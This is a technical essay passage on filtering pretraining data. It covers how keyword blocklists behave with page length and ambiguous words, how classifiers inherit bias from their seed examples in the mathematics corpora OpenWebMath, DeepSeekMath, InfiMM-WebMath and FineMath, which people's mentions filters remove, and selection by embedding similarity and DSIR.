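In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove discussion of AI, especially of AI behaving badly, to see how such discussion affects a model's own behaviour. They wrote 685 terms by hand in nine categories. Any single term from four of the categories, such as "Skynet" or "large language models", flags a document. For the other five, a document must contain both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous".

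Developers also count words to recognise ordinary prose. A general-purpose rule in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight very common English ones, such as "the" and "of", and keeps 50.4% of the data. Text length hardly matters for this rule, because even a short paragraph of English contains several of these words, but it matters much more when the listed terms are rare.

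### Long pages collect stray terms

Any long text uses an occasional word from someone else's field. Suppose listed terms turn up by chance once per 1,000 words on pages that have nothing to do with the subject. If the occurrences are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an expected count of λ, the chance of at least two hits is

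P = 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ)

If keyword matches follow a Poisson distribution and average one per 1,000 words, a 500-word page has a 9% chance of containing at least two, while a 5,000-word page has a 96% chance. A filter that requires two matches therefore keeps nearly every long page, whatever its topic.

Raising k doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that pages on the subject use listed terms ten times as often, at 10 per 1,000 words. A short relevant page then has the same expected count as a long irrelevant one, as the table shows:

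| Page | Expected hits | At least 2 hits | At least 5 hits | At least 5 hits per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic, 500 words | 0.5 | 9% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| Off topic, 5,000 words | 5 | 96% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| On topic, 500 words | 5 | 96% | 56% | 88% |
| On topic, 5,000 words | 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

No threshold on the raw keyword count can separate the two middle rows. Dividing the keyword count by the page's word count separates them well, because the relevant page uses keywords more densely.

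Counting per word works less well on very short texts. A 100-word page needs only one hit to reach 5 per 1,000, and an off-topic page of that length has about a 10% chance of containing one. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes how Cisco's team searched fine-tuning data for security questions, using 795 keywords and a threshold of one match. Matching prompts in the Alpaca dataset had an average of 1.2 matches and a density of 14.43%, while those in OpenOrca had 1.4 matches and a density of 0.8%. The matching Alpaca prompts must be only about eight words long, so one term is enough to make them look dense. A developer can guard against this by requiring a minimum count as well as a minimum density.

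A density threshold can also miss a long page with only one relevant part. In the example above, a 5,000-word article with a 500-word passage on the subject would have about 9.5 hits, or 1.9 per 1,000 words, and would fail. Scoring each passage separately would find the relevant one. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier does this by splitting long documents into chunks and flagging a document if any chunk scores too high. But longer documents have more chunks, and so more chances to be flagged by mistake, which brings back some of the length effect.

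Rules that combine two words have the same weakness. Tice and colleagues match their terms against the full text, so "robot" in the opening paragraph and "dangerous" forty paragraphs later count as a pair. If two words each occur by chance once per 1,000 words, both appear on 15% of 500-word pages and 99% of 5,000-word pages.

The Poisson model simplifies real writing, where a word that appears once is likely to appear again. A page that mentions "virus" twice offers little more evidence than a page that mentions it once, so requiring two different terms is safer than requiring two occurrences of the same one.

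*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) first selects medical pages with a classifier, then uses small models trained to imitate larger ones to rate each page on several scales, including medical-term density and educational quality, rather than only accepting or rejecting it. The developers can then choose thresholds and combine the scales, so a page full of medical terms does not have to count as a good page.

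### Words with several meanings

The Cisco team found 17 keywords that caused a large number of false matches, including "sandbox", "policy", "secure" and the abbreviations "APT", "DOS" and "C2". In security, APT stands for an advanced persistent threat, a well-resourced group of attackers, but the search ignored capitalisation, so it would also match the adjective "apt". The team left out these 17 terms when deciding whether a prompt was about security.

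Removing an ambiguous word from the keyword list can make the filter miss pages that discuss security policy in general language, since they may contain few of the other terms. Keeping the word but requiring another term beside it is a compromise, though the length effect makes this less reliable on long pages.

Tice and colleagues kept some ambiguous words on their list of terms that flag a document at once. One is "transformer", which is both the neural network design behind most language models and a piece of electrical equipment, so the rule would remove a page about power supplies that uses the word.

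Another remedy is to list words that indicate the wrong meaning. To build the astronomy model AstroSage, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (*Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, 2024) started from Wikipedia's astronomy and astrophysics categories and their subcategories, then added the articles linked from there. Links quickly lead off the subject; an article on a planet, for example, may link to the god it is named after. The team therefore excluded articles with a list of a few dozen words, among them "deity", "mythological", "cyberspace" and "sports", which left nearly 30,000 articles.

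Filtering on these words probably removed far more irrelevant articles than relevant ones, because links were the main source of the problem. But if the rule searched the full text, it could also have removed articles on constellations, comets or the history of astronomy that mention mythology. The loss would matter little to AstroSage, which learned mostly from research papers, but more to a model meant to answer questions from the public.

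### Pages that use other words

A keyword list also misses pages that discuss the subject in different words. A security specialist writes "ransomware", while someone asking for help may write that a virus has locked their photos. Choosing rare, technical terms reduces false matches but misses more of these pages, because ordinary writers use everyday words.

O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist caught 98% of target documents, but their test hardly measures how often it misses plain-language text. Most of the target documents were research papers or versions that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. The instructions for articles and lectures told the model to keep all technical terminology. The test also included some web pages, but the blocklist could not miss these because the researchers had taken them from pages it had already flagged. The 98%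 therefore applies to text written in the vocabulary of research papers, and recall on plain-language text could be much lower.

Exact matching also misses variant spellings. The published sample from this list contains "hematopoiesis", the American spelling of the term for blood formation, which does not match the British "haematopoiesis". It also contains a misspelled disease name, "haemophagocytic lymphohistocytosis" (the second word should end in "-histiocytosis"), which matches only pages with the same mistake.

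English keyword lists leave a larger gap in other languages. The Cisco team's keywords matched almost nothing in non-English prompts, which made the share of security prompts look too low, so the team used a language detector to exclude those prompts from the count. Excluding them corrects the estimate, but a developer who did the same when building a corpus would lose the text. Translating the list would help, although each language has its own ambiguous words. *Where Does the Signal Live?* avoided the problem by selecting medical pages with a multilingual classifier.

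### Measuring what a blocklist removes

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 58% on a test set of mostly biology documents. The reported figures imply that it flagged more than half of the non-target documents. The test was severe because general biology papers share much of their vocabulary with the papers the team wanted to remove. Adding the already flagged web pages lowered the precision to 44%. Neither figure measures precision on the whole web, where target documents are much rarer.

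The researchers designed a second stage, in which a classifier reviews flagged documents. They tried both stages on the main training corpus in an additional experiment. For the two filtered models in their main comparison, they filtered that corpus with the blocklist alone and dropped all flagged documents, about 34.5 million or 8.42% of the total. The share of text lost was probably larger, because long pages are more likely to contain two blocklisted terms.

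For one of those two models, they did use the classifier on a smaller, higher-quality corpus that the models trained on last. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents in that corpus and the two stages together removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of those the blocklist flagged. Because the classifier was set to reject a document on slight suspicion, at least that many of the blocklist's matches were probably wrong.

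A small manual check found similar errors. Most of the flagged Stack Exchange posts appeared to be false matches, as did many web pages about the economic and social effects of COVID-19. One flagged document was about drought monitoring. The models still showed no measured loss of general ability, perhaps because a corpus of 500 billion tokens contains plenty of similar text.

Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, 230 of which described AI or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people. They required their keyword list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The finished list flagged 9.30% of the main corpus and 7.88% of the later, higher-quality one. The flagged text included ordinary writing about science, software, biology, ecology, government and the military, and the most frequent triggers included technical terms such as "machine learning"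 and "neural networks". The researchers accepted this loss for their experiment and describe the method as likely unsuitable for production models.

Perfect recall on 230 documents is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team designed the list to catch those documents. Even a fresh random sample of 230 relevant documents with no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 1.3%, at the 95% confidence level. In a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, a filter with that miss rate could miss many relevant pages.

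### Whose text the lists remove

The best-known blocklist in language modelling is a list of obscene words from the image company Shutterstock, which Google's researchers used to clean C4. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined that corpus in 2021 and found that the filtering was associated with a drop in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026).

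Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on samples of English pages from Common Crawl. They identified the people named on each page, looked up their gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" in their study covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Four of the filters gave these results:

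| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, a hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Classifier preferring text like Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Classifier preferring pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men. Because it removed few mentions of anyone, women's share of mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The classifier based on Reddit links raised women's share to 24.7%.

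Losses were heavier in some groups than the small average suggests. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, although that occupation was not among the five most common before filtering. The filters also removed post-colonial women who worked as models unusually often. Some matches had little to do with harm. HateBase's five most frequent matches included "married to" and "dykes", which can also mean flood barriers. The study covers only people with Wikidata entries, who are disproportionately Western and male, so it cannot measure the effect on private individuals or their writing.

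For a specialised model, the subject of the lost pages may matter more than the people named on them. One of the five most frequent matches for C4's list was "sex", a word that is hard to avoid on pages about contraception, genetics and sexually transmitted infections. A mathematics corpus drawn from C4 would lose almost nothing to this filter, but a medical corpus would have gaps in reproductive and sexual health. No list of medical terms could fill those gaps, because the filter had already removed the pages.

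## Classifiers trained on examples that a marker picked out

The quality of a keyword list depends on who chose the words. A classifier learns which words to use and how much weight to give each, but it needs hundreds of thousands of labelled pages. Labelling that many by hand would take too long, so developers label pages as mathematical if they contain a marker. The classifier learns which words tend to appear on those pages and can then find mathematical pages that lack the marker. It also learns whatever else the marked pages have in common, including their level, their genre and the way their authors write.

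### How MathScore learns from LaTeX

Paster and colleagues trained MathScore, the classifier in the OpenWebMath pipeline, on several hundred thousand pages from an early version of that pipeline. They labelled each page by whether it contained any of the 100 most common LaTeX commands, deleted all the LaTeX, and trained a fastText model to predict the label from the remaining words. Deleting the LaTeX kept the model from relying on backslashes, which a text search can already find, so it had to use surrounding words such as "theorem" or "derivative".

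The final filter applies a threshold of 0.17 to pages with recognised LaTeX and 0.8 to the rest. The low threshold is consistent with a manual check in which pages scoring under 0.2 very rarely contained useful mathematics. It removes only clear failures, such as a shopping page on a site that loads MathJax everywhere. The threshold for the other pages is higher because they lack LaTeX as evidence of mathematics. It admits the documents with no extractable formula, which make up about 540,000 pages of the finished corpus.

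Even a perfect version of MathScore would not measure whether a page is mathematical, because its label records something else. If only mathematical pages contain LaTeX, the ideal score for a page with words w is

P(LaTeX | w) = P(mathematical | w) × P(LaTeX | mathematical, w)

The score is the probability that the page is mathematical, multiplied by the probability that a mathematical page with those words contains LaTeX. If the second factor were the same for all mathematics, it would reduce every score by the same proportion and leave the ranking correct. But suppose that 90% of pages about lemmas contain LaTeX and only 10% of pages about sharing apples do. Even if all these pages are certainly mathematical, their ideal scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so the 0.8 threshold keeps the pages about lemmas and rejects the pages about sharing apples. More training data would not help, because 0.1 is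 the correct probability that a page about sharing apples has a positive label.

The fallback therefore works best for pages whose authors write like LaTeX users but whose LaTeX is missing or unreadable. A primary-school teacher's page has to pass the higher threshold and also gets a lower score.

A third check in the same pipeline has a similar slant because it measures pages against research writing. It removes pages with a perplexity above 15,000 under a simple language model trained on ProofPile, the collection of papers, textbooks and reference sites. The limit is so high that the check probably removes little except garbled text.

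### A second opinion on OpenWebMath

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) judged in *MathCoder2* that a significant portion of OpenWebMath was unrelated to mathematics. They used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a general language model, to remove the irrelevant pages. This cut the corpus from 6.3 million documents to 2.8 million, and from 13.7 billion tokens to 4.8 billion.

That result is much less favourable than Paster and colleagues' own survey, in which 12% of documents fell outside mathematics and related subjects. Much of the gap may come from how mathematics is defined, because a model asked about mathematics may reject the physics and economics pages that OpenWebMath includes by design.

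The removed text seems to have made little difference. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored about the same on standard mathematics tests after training on either version, though the smaller one had only about a third of the text. Low precision here therefore mainly wasted computation.

### The DeepSeekMath loop

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used OpenWebMath as the seed set for a corpus more than eight times its size. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, started from Common Crawl, which still held 40 billion pages after they removed duplicates, and repeated the following steps:

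1. Train a fastText classifier on 500,000 random OpenWebMath pages as positive examples and 500,000 random Common Crawl pages as negative ones.
2. Collect the pages that the classifier identifies as mathematical, rank them by score and keep the top of the list.
3. Group Common Crawl by website and find the sites where the loop has kept more than 10% of the pages, such as the research forum MathOverflow.
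4. Annotate by hand which parts of those sites hold mathematics, for example MathOverflow's question pages.
5. Add the pages from those parts that the loop had missed to the positive examples, and train the classifier again.

To decide how much of the ranked list to keep, the team trained models on the top 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens. It kept 40 billion in the first round. After four rounds it had 35.5 million pages containing 120 billion tokens.

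The classifier represents each word, and each run of two or three words, by 256 numbers, averages these over the page, and computes the score from the average. It ignores words and runs that occur fewer than three times in the training examples, which are its only source of information about mathematics.

Shao and colleagues found that the first round had missed many mathematical pages, and they blamed positive examples that lacked "sufficient diversity". This is seed-set bias, in which a classifier finds more of what its seed set contains. The seed set here was OpenWebMath, which consists mostly of pages with LaTeX and pages with similar wording.

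The negative examples probably made the bias worse. If mathematics makes up 0.5–0.8% of the web, roughly 2,500 to 4,000 of the 500,000 random pages were mathematical, and the classifier was trained to reject pages like them. This hardly matters for university mathematics, because correctly labelled examples far outnumber the mislabelled ones. But a kind of page that rarely appears in OpenWebMath, such as a worksheet of sums written in words, may have appeared mainly among the negative examples.

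Language is a similar problem. OpenWebMath is entirely in English, while random web pages come in many languages, so the first classifier may have treated non-English words as evidence against mathematics. The finished corpus still contains a lot of Chinese, which may have entered through the hand-annotated sites. Classifiers trained on English are generally unreliable on other languages. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) found that one popular quality classifier gave non-English websites a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, while another favoured English.

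### Why searching by website works, and where it fails

The third step uses the fact that pages on one website resemble each other. Ostendorff scored three million pages with ten fastText classifiers, six for general quality and four for topics such as science and medicine. Differences between websites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores. The share of good pages in a sample of three from a site had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the share among the site's other pages. None of the classifiers targeted mathematics, but a forum devoted to one subject should be at least as uniform as these sites.

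A site that passes the 10% rule is therefore a good place to look for pages the classifier missed, and people can recognise those pages even when their wording is unlike the seed set's. New kinds of writing can enter in bulk only at this point in the loop.

However, roughly half of the variation lies within websites, and the rule ignores mathematics on sites that are mostly about something else. A newspaper with a million pages, 500 of them mathematical puzzles, is 0.05% mathematics and could never qualify. A primary-school mathematics site also fails if the classifier recognises only 5% of its worksheets, and nobody checks the other 95%.

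### Why 98% agreement does not mean full coverage

The team stopped because nearly 98% of the data in the fourth round had already turned up in the third. Another round would have added little, but that does not mean the loop had found most of the mathematics in Common Crawl.

The third round had already found 98% of the mathematics that the fourth round found. If the two searches were independent, that share would estimate the third round's recall, much as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. But both rounds used the same method and almost the same examples, so a page that one missed was very likely to be missed by the other, and 98% is probably an overestimate.

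Suppose that Common Crawl holds 100 million mathematical pages, 60 million written in the style of the seed set and 40 million in plainer language. Each round finds nearly the same 54 million pages in the seed style and none of the plainer ones. The rounds share 98% of their pages, but recall is 54%.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues later built Nemotron-CC-Math, whose larger version draws on four earlier corpora and has 101 million documents after the removal of duplicates and low-scoring pages. That is nearly three times DeepSeekMath's total, but the difference does not measure what the loop missed, because some of the extra pages are newer than DeepSeekMath and others would have ranked below its cut-off. A fairer test would take mathematical pages from a source that played no part in the loop, such as a teachers' directory of worksheets, and count how many the loop had collected.

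### InfiMM-WebMath and the threshold of 0.4

*InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (Han, Jian and colleagues, 2024), a project led by the technology company ByteDance, splits the filtering between two classifiers. The first, which aims for recall, was again trained on half a million OpenWebMath pages as positives, with as many pages from the team's own extraction as negatives. The team's extractor inserts image links into the text, so the researchers deleted these from the negatives. Otherwise the classifier could have learned to tell the two sets apart by the links alone.

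They deliberately set a low threshold of 0.4, which reduced 57.2 billion Chinese and English pages to 9.5 billion, or about one in six. If less than 1% of the original pages were mathematical, precision was at most about 6%, even if the classifier missed none of them.

Removing duplicates and applying a few simple rules left 3.8 billion pages, and the second classifier cut these to 24 million, about one in 160. The low threshold therefore keeps borderline pages only until the second classifier runs, and the examples used to train that classifier determine which pages remain.

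To make those examples, Han and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B score about a million pages from 0 to 10 for mathematical value. They used the 640,000 that scored at least 6 as positives, which is a surprisingly high share. If the million pages were a random sample of the pool, as the paper states, the pool would hold about 2.4 billion good mathematical pages, a hundred times what the classifier kept. Either Llama's scores were too high, and many of the positives are poor pages, or the sample came from a part of the pool with more good mathematical pages.

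The scoring prompt also makes notation a marker again, with an instruction to pay "special attention" to equations. A page needs some equations to score 4 to 6 points, and a significant number to score 6 to 8. A clear explanation of percentages in words would be unlikely to reach 6, however useful it was to a pupil.

The team did remove one bias against elementary text. Before training the second classifier, it converted words to lower case and to their dictionary forms, and replaced every number with the same placeholder. A specific number such as 347 is so rare that it carries almost no signal, but a placeholder for any number appears often in arithmetic. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, the share that the classifier recognised as mathematical rose from 48.74% to 72.15%, so the improved version still rejected more than a quarter of them. The researchers call this share accuracy,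 but it measures only recall, because every test item is mathematical and a classifier that accepted everything would score 100%.

Han and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced the second fastText model with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters. The larger classifier selected longer documents, averaging 2,500 tokens instead of 1,700. A model trained on those documents did worse on school word problems, which are short, and slightly better on science exams.

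### How the FineMath label sets the level

Researchers at Hugging Face found that OpenWebMath and InfiMM-WebMath had too little step-by-step reasoning and too many academic papers on advanced topics. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built FineMath in response. They started with the 5.8 billion pages of FineWeb, a general web corpus, and had Llama 3.1 70B grade pages on a three-point scale. Llama gave the third point only for step-by-step solutions at a level up to high school or early university. The researchers then trained a classifier on those grades and used it to score the pages.

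FineMath then widened the search by website. It took every site with at least 10 pages scoring 2 or more, added sites with at least 10 pages in OpenWebMath or InfiMM-WebMath, and retrieved all the pages it could find on them, 7.1 billion in total. DeepSeekMath chooses sites by the share of their pages that are mathematical and FineMath by the number, so the two rules favour different sites. The newspaper with 500 puzzles would pass FineMath's rule if the classifier recognised ten of them. A hobbyist's site with 30 pages, eight of them on mathematics, could pass DeepSeekMath's rule but not FineMath's.

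The second and final classifier learned from a five-point scale:

- one point for any mathematical content, even on a page that converts currencies;
- a second for touching on mathematical topics, even in a paper that is "too advanced";
- a third for problem solving or logical reasoning;
- a fourth for step-by-step solutions at an appropriate level, as in a textbook chapter;
- a fifth for outstanding value in teaching middle-school or high-school mathematics.

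The points accumulate, so if the classifier follows the scale, a research paper can get three points but not four. FineMath has one version with all pages scoring 3 or more (34 billion tokens) and another with pages scoring 4 or more (10 billion). A developer who picks the second because it seems to be better text also removes most research mathematics. The InfiMM-WebMath prompt instead gives its highest marks to pages full of equations with "profound insights into mathematical theories", a description that could fit many papers. The two labels also differ in practice. When Ben Allal and colleagues applied their classifier to InfiMM-WebMath's 40 billion tokens, about half scored 3 or more and only a fifth scored 4 or more.

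A single quality score combines how good a page is with how hard it is. In the notation of the first section, s(x) is close to zero for an excellent paper on topology and much higher for an ordinary algebra tutorial. Worksheets without answers get at most three points, because the fourth requires solutions. Favouring school-level pages is sensible for a small model that should solve school problems. These pages also match the level of GSM8K and MATH, so higher scores on those tests partly result from selecting pages at that level. A model meant to write proofs would need research mathematics from another source.

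The examples behind the four corpora compare as follows:

| Corpus | First positive examples | Later positive examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | Pages with common LaTeX commands | None | 14.7 billion |
| DeepSeekMath | OpenWebMath pages | Missed pages from hand-annotated parts of websites | 120 billion |
| InfiMM-WebMath | OpenWebMath pages | Pages that Llama scored 6 or more out of 10 | 40 billion |
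| FineMath, score 3 or more | Pages that Llama graded on three points | Pages that Llama graded on five points | 34 billion |

### NVIDIA's objection to light classifiers

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, tried a light classifier for Nemotron-CC-Math and abandoned it for two reasons. First, mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, so finding 1,000 mathematical pages by random sampling would mean reading more than 100,000, which makes it very hard to label a reliable test set by hand. Second, a classifier that has to read every page in the archive must use about as little compute as fastText and work on crudely extracted text. A model that simple cannot separate mathematics cleanly from other subjects, so attempts to raise its recall led to "drastic drops in precision".

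They publish no measurements of this, but it is plausible because mathematical pages are rare. Suppose that 1% of pages are mathematical and that a lower threshold raises recall from 80% to 90%. If the filter then wrongly keeps 2% of other pages instead of 0.5%, precision falls from 62% to 31%.

Lu and colleagues' results also support the objection. They trained a fastText classifier on the cleaned version of OpenWebMath, so its positive examples were unusually pure. The classifier picked out 22.1 billion tokens from a general corpus. Mixtral then labelled some of these pages, and a second fastText model trained on its labels kept only 6.4 billion of those tokens. If the second model was right, more than two-thirds of what the first had found was not useful mathematics.

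Some errors remain at any threshold, because a fastText score is an average over words. Repeating a passage barely changes the average, which may explain why the repetitive MegaMath pages about an integral calculator and finding an angle scored 0.9997 and 0.989 for mathematics. A wrong solution uses nearly the same words as a correct one, so it gets nearly the same score. Like keyword density, the average misses a long article with only one relevant passage.

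The objection applies less to changing the examples than to lowering the threshold. Shao and colleagues' loop added kinds of pages that the first classifier had not recognised, which can raise recall without admitting more of everything else. The objection also applies less to a light classifier used only for a first pass, as in the cascade in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, although the heavier models cannot restore what the light classifier removes.

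NVIDIA instead merged the page lists of four existing corpora, but light classifiers had already helped to choose those pages. The lists are also not independent of each other. InfiMM-WebMath took its first positive examples from OpenWebMath, and FineMath drew some of its websites from both, so a page that OpenWebMath missed because it had no LaTeX was probably less likely to appear in the others.

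## Selecting text by embedding similarity

The classifiers in the previous section recognise mathematics by its words, so a page that explains the subject in unusual words can score badly. Embeddings can place two texts close together even when they share few words, so similarity selection needs only a seed set of good pages, not a list of terms or a search for LaTeX. Closeness to the seed pages is still a domain marker, though, and it depends on much more than the subject.

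### Three ways to measure closeness

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of both embeddings means that only their directions matter. The result is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

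Three rules turn this measure into a filter:

- Distance to the average: the filter averages the seed embeddings and compares each page with that single point.
- Distance to the nearest seed: it compares each page with every seed document and uses the highest similarity.
- Cluster membership: it divides the whole collection into groups of similar pages, usually with the k-means algorithm, and keeps the groups that contain seed documents.

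The first rule needs only one comparison per page, but it works badly when the seed set is varied. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, so each text is a direction on a flat sheet. Textbook prose lies at 0° and forum answers lie at 80°. The average of a seed set with equal amounts of both lies at 40°.

| Page | Direction | Similarity to the average | Similarity to the nearest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
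| Textbook page | 0° | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Forum answer | 80° | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Off-topic page | 40° | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The off-topic page has a similarity of 1 to the average embedding, although it resembles neither genre. A threshold of 0.9 would keep every page between about 14° and 66° and exclude both genres. To keep them, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.77, which would also admit every page between them.

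The mix of genres in the seed set matters too. If 80% of the seeds are textbook pages, the average moves to about 13°. Textbook pages then score 0.97 and forum answers 0.40, so an ordinary threshold removes forum answers even though they make up a fifth of the seed set.

The nearest-seed rule handles this example correctly, but it gives every seed its own neighbourhood, so one login page left in the seed set by mistake brings in other login pages. The result of clustering depends on the number of groups. With one group around each genre, the off-topic page falls on the boundary, and the filter keeps it whichever group it joins. With three, it may get a group without any seeds, which the filter drops. None of the rules finds a kind of page that is far from every seed, such as a worksheet at 150°.

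Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an off-topic page will rarely match the average of the seed embeddings exactly. But if the seeds point in different directions, their average can still be unlike any of them.

### What the score responds to

An embedding combines a text's subject, vocabulary, genre and language in a single vector. *Concepts or Skills?* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, separates concepts from skills. It embeds each instruction once for the concepts it mentions and once for the skills it requires, then finds the nearest neighbours in each space, so the same pool gives two different training sets. A developer building a mathematics model has a similar choice, because the nearest neighbours of an algebra problem could be pages about algebra or other problems that need several steps of reasoning.

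Nguyen, Ting and colleagues (2023), in *AstroLLaMA*, compared embeddings from a general OpenAI model with those from their own model, which was trained on astronomy abstracts. In one example, the general model gave a similarity of 78.5% between a paper on turbulence in magnetised plasma and a comment on the law of electric force in a strongly magnetised vacuum, while AstroLLaMA gave 36.3%. The team attributes the general model's higher score to a keyword the two texts share. For a survey of a nebula and a study of star formation, which are closely related but share no keywords, the general model gave 82.4% and AstroLLaMA 92.8%.

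A score of 78.5% from the general embedding is ordinary for two papers with little in common, since most pairs among 10,000 random astronomy abstracts scored between 70% and 90%. The general embedding also ranked the related pair above the unrelated one, though by only 4 points, while AstroLLaMA separated them by 56. A filter that keeps a fixed number of pages uses only the ranking, so a wider spread of scores is not an advantage in itself. But a developer who sets a threshold of 0.75 because it sounds strict could let through most pages from neighbouring subjects. The team picked these pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how often either model goes wrong.

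Wang and colleagues tried embedding-based filters when they collected web pages for MathPile, but reported poor recall and used their LaTeX rule instead. They give no figures and do not describe the seed set. The result is still surprising, because the LaTeX rule probably misses a lot of mathematics too. One likely cause of the poor recall is that mathematical writing, from proofs to homework help, is spread widely across the embedding space, so a threshold strict enough to exclude physics and computer code also excludes some mathematics.

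### Why keeping the top scores narrows a corpus

Whichever rule produces the scores, developers usually keep the highest-scoring pages, which favours the most typical ones. If the seed set is mostly textbooks with some forum answers, pages like the textbooks are selected first, and forum answers get in only if there is room left.

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, proposed a method called DSIR that tries to reproduce the whole mixture. It gives each page a weight:

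w(x) = p_target(x) / p_raw(x)

Here p_target(x) is the probability of drawing page x from the target, the kind of text the developer wants, and p_raw(x) is the probability of drawing it from the raw collection. The filter picks pages at random, with probability proportional to their weights w(x). In the notation of the first section, s(x) is then proportional to w(x), so p_raw(x) cancels and the kept text has the target distribution.

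Suppose a pool of a million pages contains 1,000 textbook pages and 4,000 forum answers, and the target is 60% textbook and 40% forum. A textbook page has weight 0.6/0.001 = 600 and a forum answer has weight 0.4/0.004 = 100. Keeping the 100 highest weights gives 100 textbook pages, while drawing 100 pages by weight gives about 60 textbook pages and 40 forum answers. The match to the target weakens as the supply runs out, because each page can be drawn only once. Drawing 1,000 pages would give about 530 textbook pages and 470 forum answers.

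Nobody can measure the probability of an individual web page, so DSIR estimates it from simple features:

1. It assigns every word and pair of neighbouring words to one of 10,000 buckets and counts how often each bucket occurs in the target sample and in the raw data.
2. It computes a page's probability under each set of frequencies by multiplying the probabilities of all its words and pairs, then divides the two results to get the weight.
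3. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each weight and keeps the highest totals, which is equivalent to drawing pages by weight without repeats.

The method takes little computation, choosing 100 million documents from The Pile in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores. A version that used neural embeddings instead of word counts took far more computation and did not improve the results.

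Xie and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, they continued pretraining RoBERTa, a general language model, on text chosen for one of eight classification tasks in computer science, biomedicine, news and reviews. In the second, they trained a general model from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target, and tested it on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks. The first column below gives F1, which combines precision and recall, and the second gives accuracy.

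| How they chose the text | Eight domain tasks | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.58 | 80.25 |
| Classifier scores with added noise | 82.88 | 79.85 |
| Highest classifier scores | 83.65 | 81.47 |
| Highest DSIR weights | not tested | 81.38 |
| DSIR resampling | 83.76 | 82.30 |

For the general model, resampling beat selecting the text with the highest weights by 0.9 points. For the domain tasks, it beat selecting the text with the highest classifier scores by only 0.1, much less than the variation between repeated runs on most tasks. The researchers suggest that variety matters less within a domain. The test design may also explain the small difference, because the target for each task was that task's own text, which favours a corpus very similar to it. When the researchers instead trained on text chosen for the least suitable of the eight targets, F1 fell by 6% on average.

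DSIR can only reproduce the target sample it receives. If the sample contains no school worksheets, pages like them get a very low weight. DSIR also favours short documents. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that the log weight is a sum of one term for every word and word pair, and that these terms are negative on average for ordinary web text. A typical page of 2,000 words therefore scores far lower than a typical page of 200. Averaging the terms instead of summing them reduces this bias. Xie and colleagues largely avoided it because they had cut The Pile into pieces of 128 words.

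### Similar text is not always useful text

In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) tested whether training on text that resembles a task helps a model do it. They trained 125-million-parameter models on 6 billion tokens from C4, using either a fastText classifier or DSIR to select text for one of four tasks. Neither method consistently beat random selection on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, or on a set of algorithm problems. Both did well on LAMBADA, where the model completes a passage.

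Their own method estimates how much each piece of training text would lower the model's error on the target task, and it performed best on all four tasks. For SQuAD, it often chose text containing questions and answers in a different format, while DSIR chose encyclopedic prose that looked more like the SQuAD passages. Some of the text their method chose for other tasks looked like nonsense. These comparisons used word-based similarity and very small models, but they test an assumption that embedding filters also make, that the closest text is the most useful.

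An experiment with embeddings comes from Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*. They trained models of 124 and 720 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb. In their similarity baseline, the seed set consists of training questions from five multiple-choice tests, mostly of science and common sense, and the filter compares each page with the average seed embedding. It reads a window of pages and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so a larger window makes the selection stricter. The 720-million-parameter model gave these results, where a lower loss is better:

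| Text kept | Accuracy on the five targeted tests | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 55.1% | 42.9% | 2.590 |
| 1 token in 4 | 58.3% | 44.7% | 2.708 |
| 1 token in 16 | 60.8% | 38.9% | 2.873 |
| 1 token in 64 | 60.7% | 32.9% | 3.015 |

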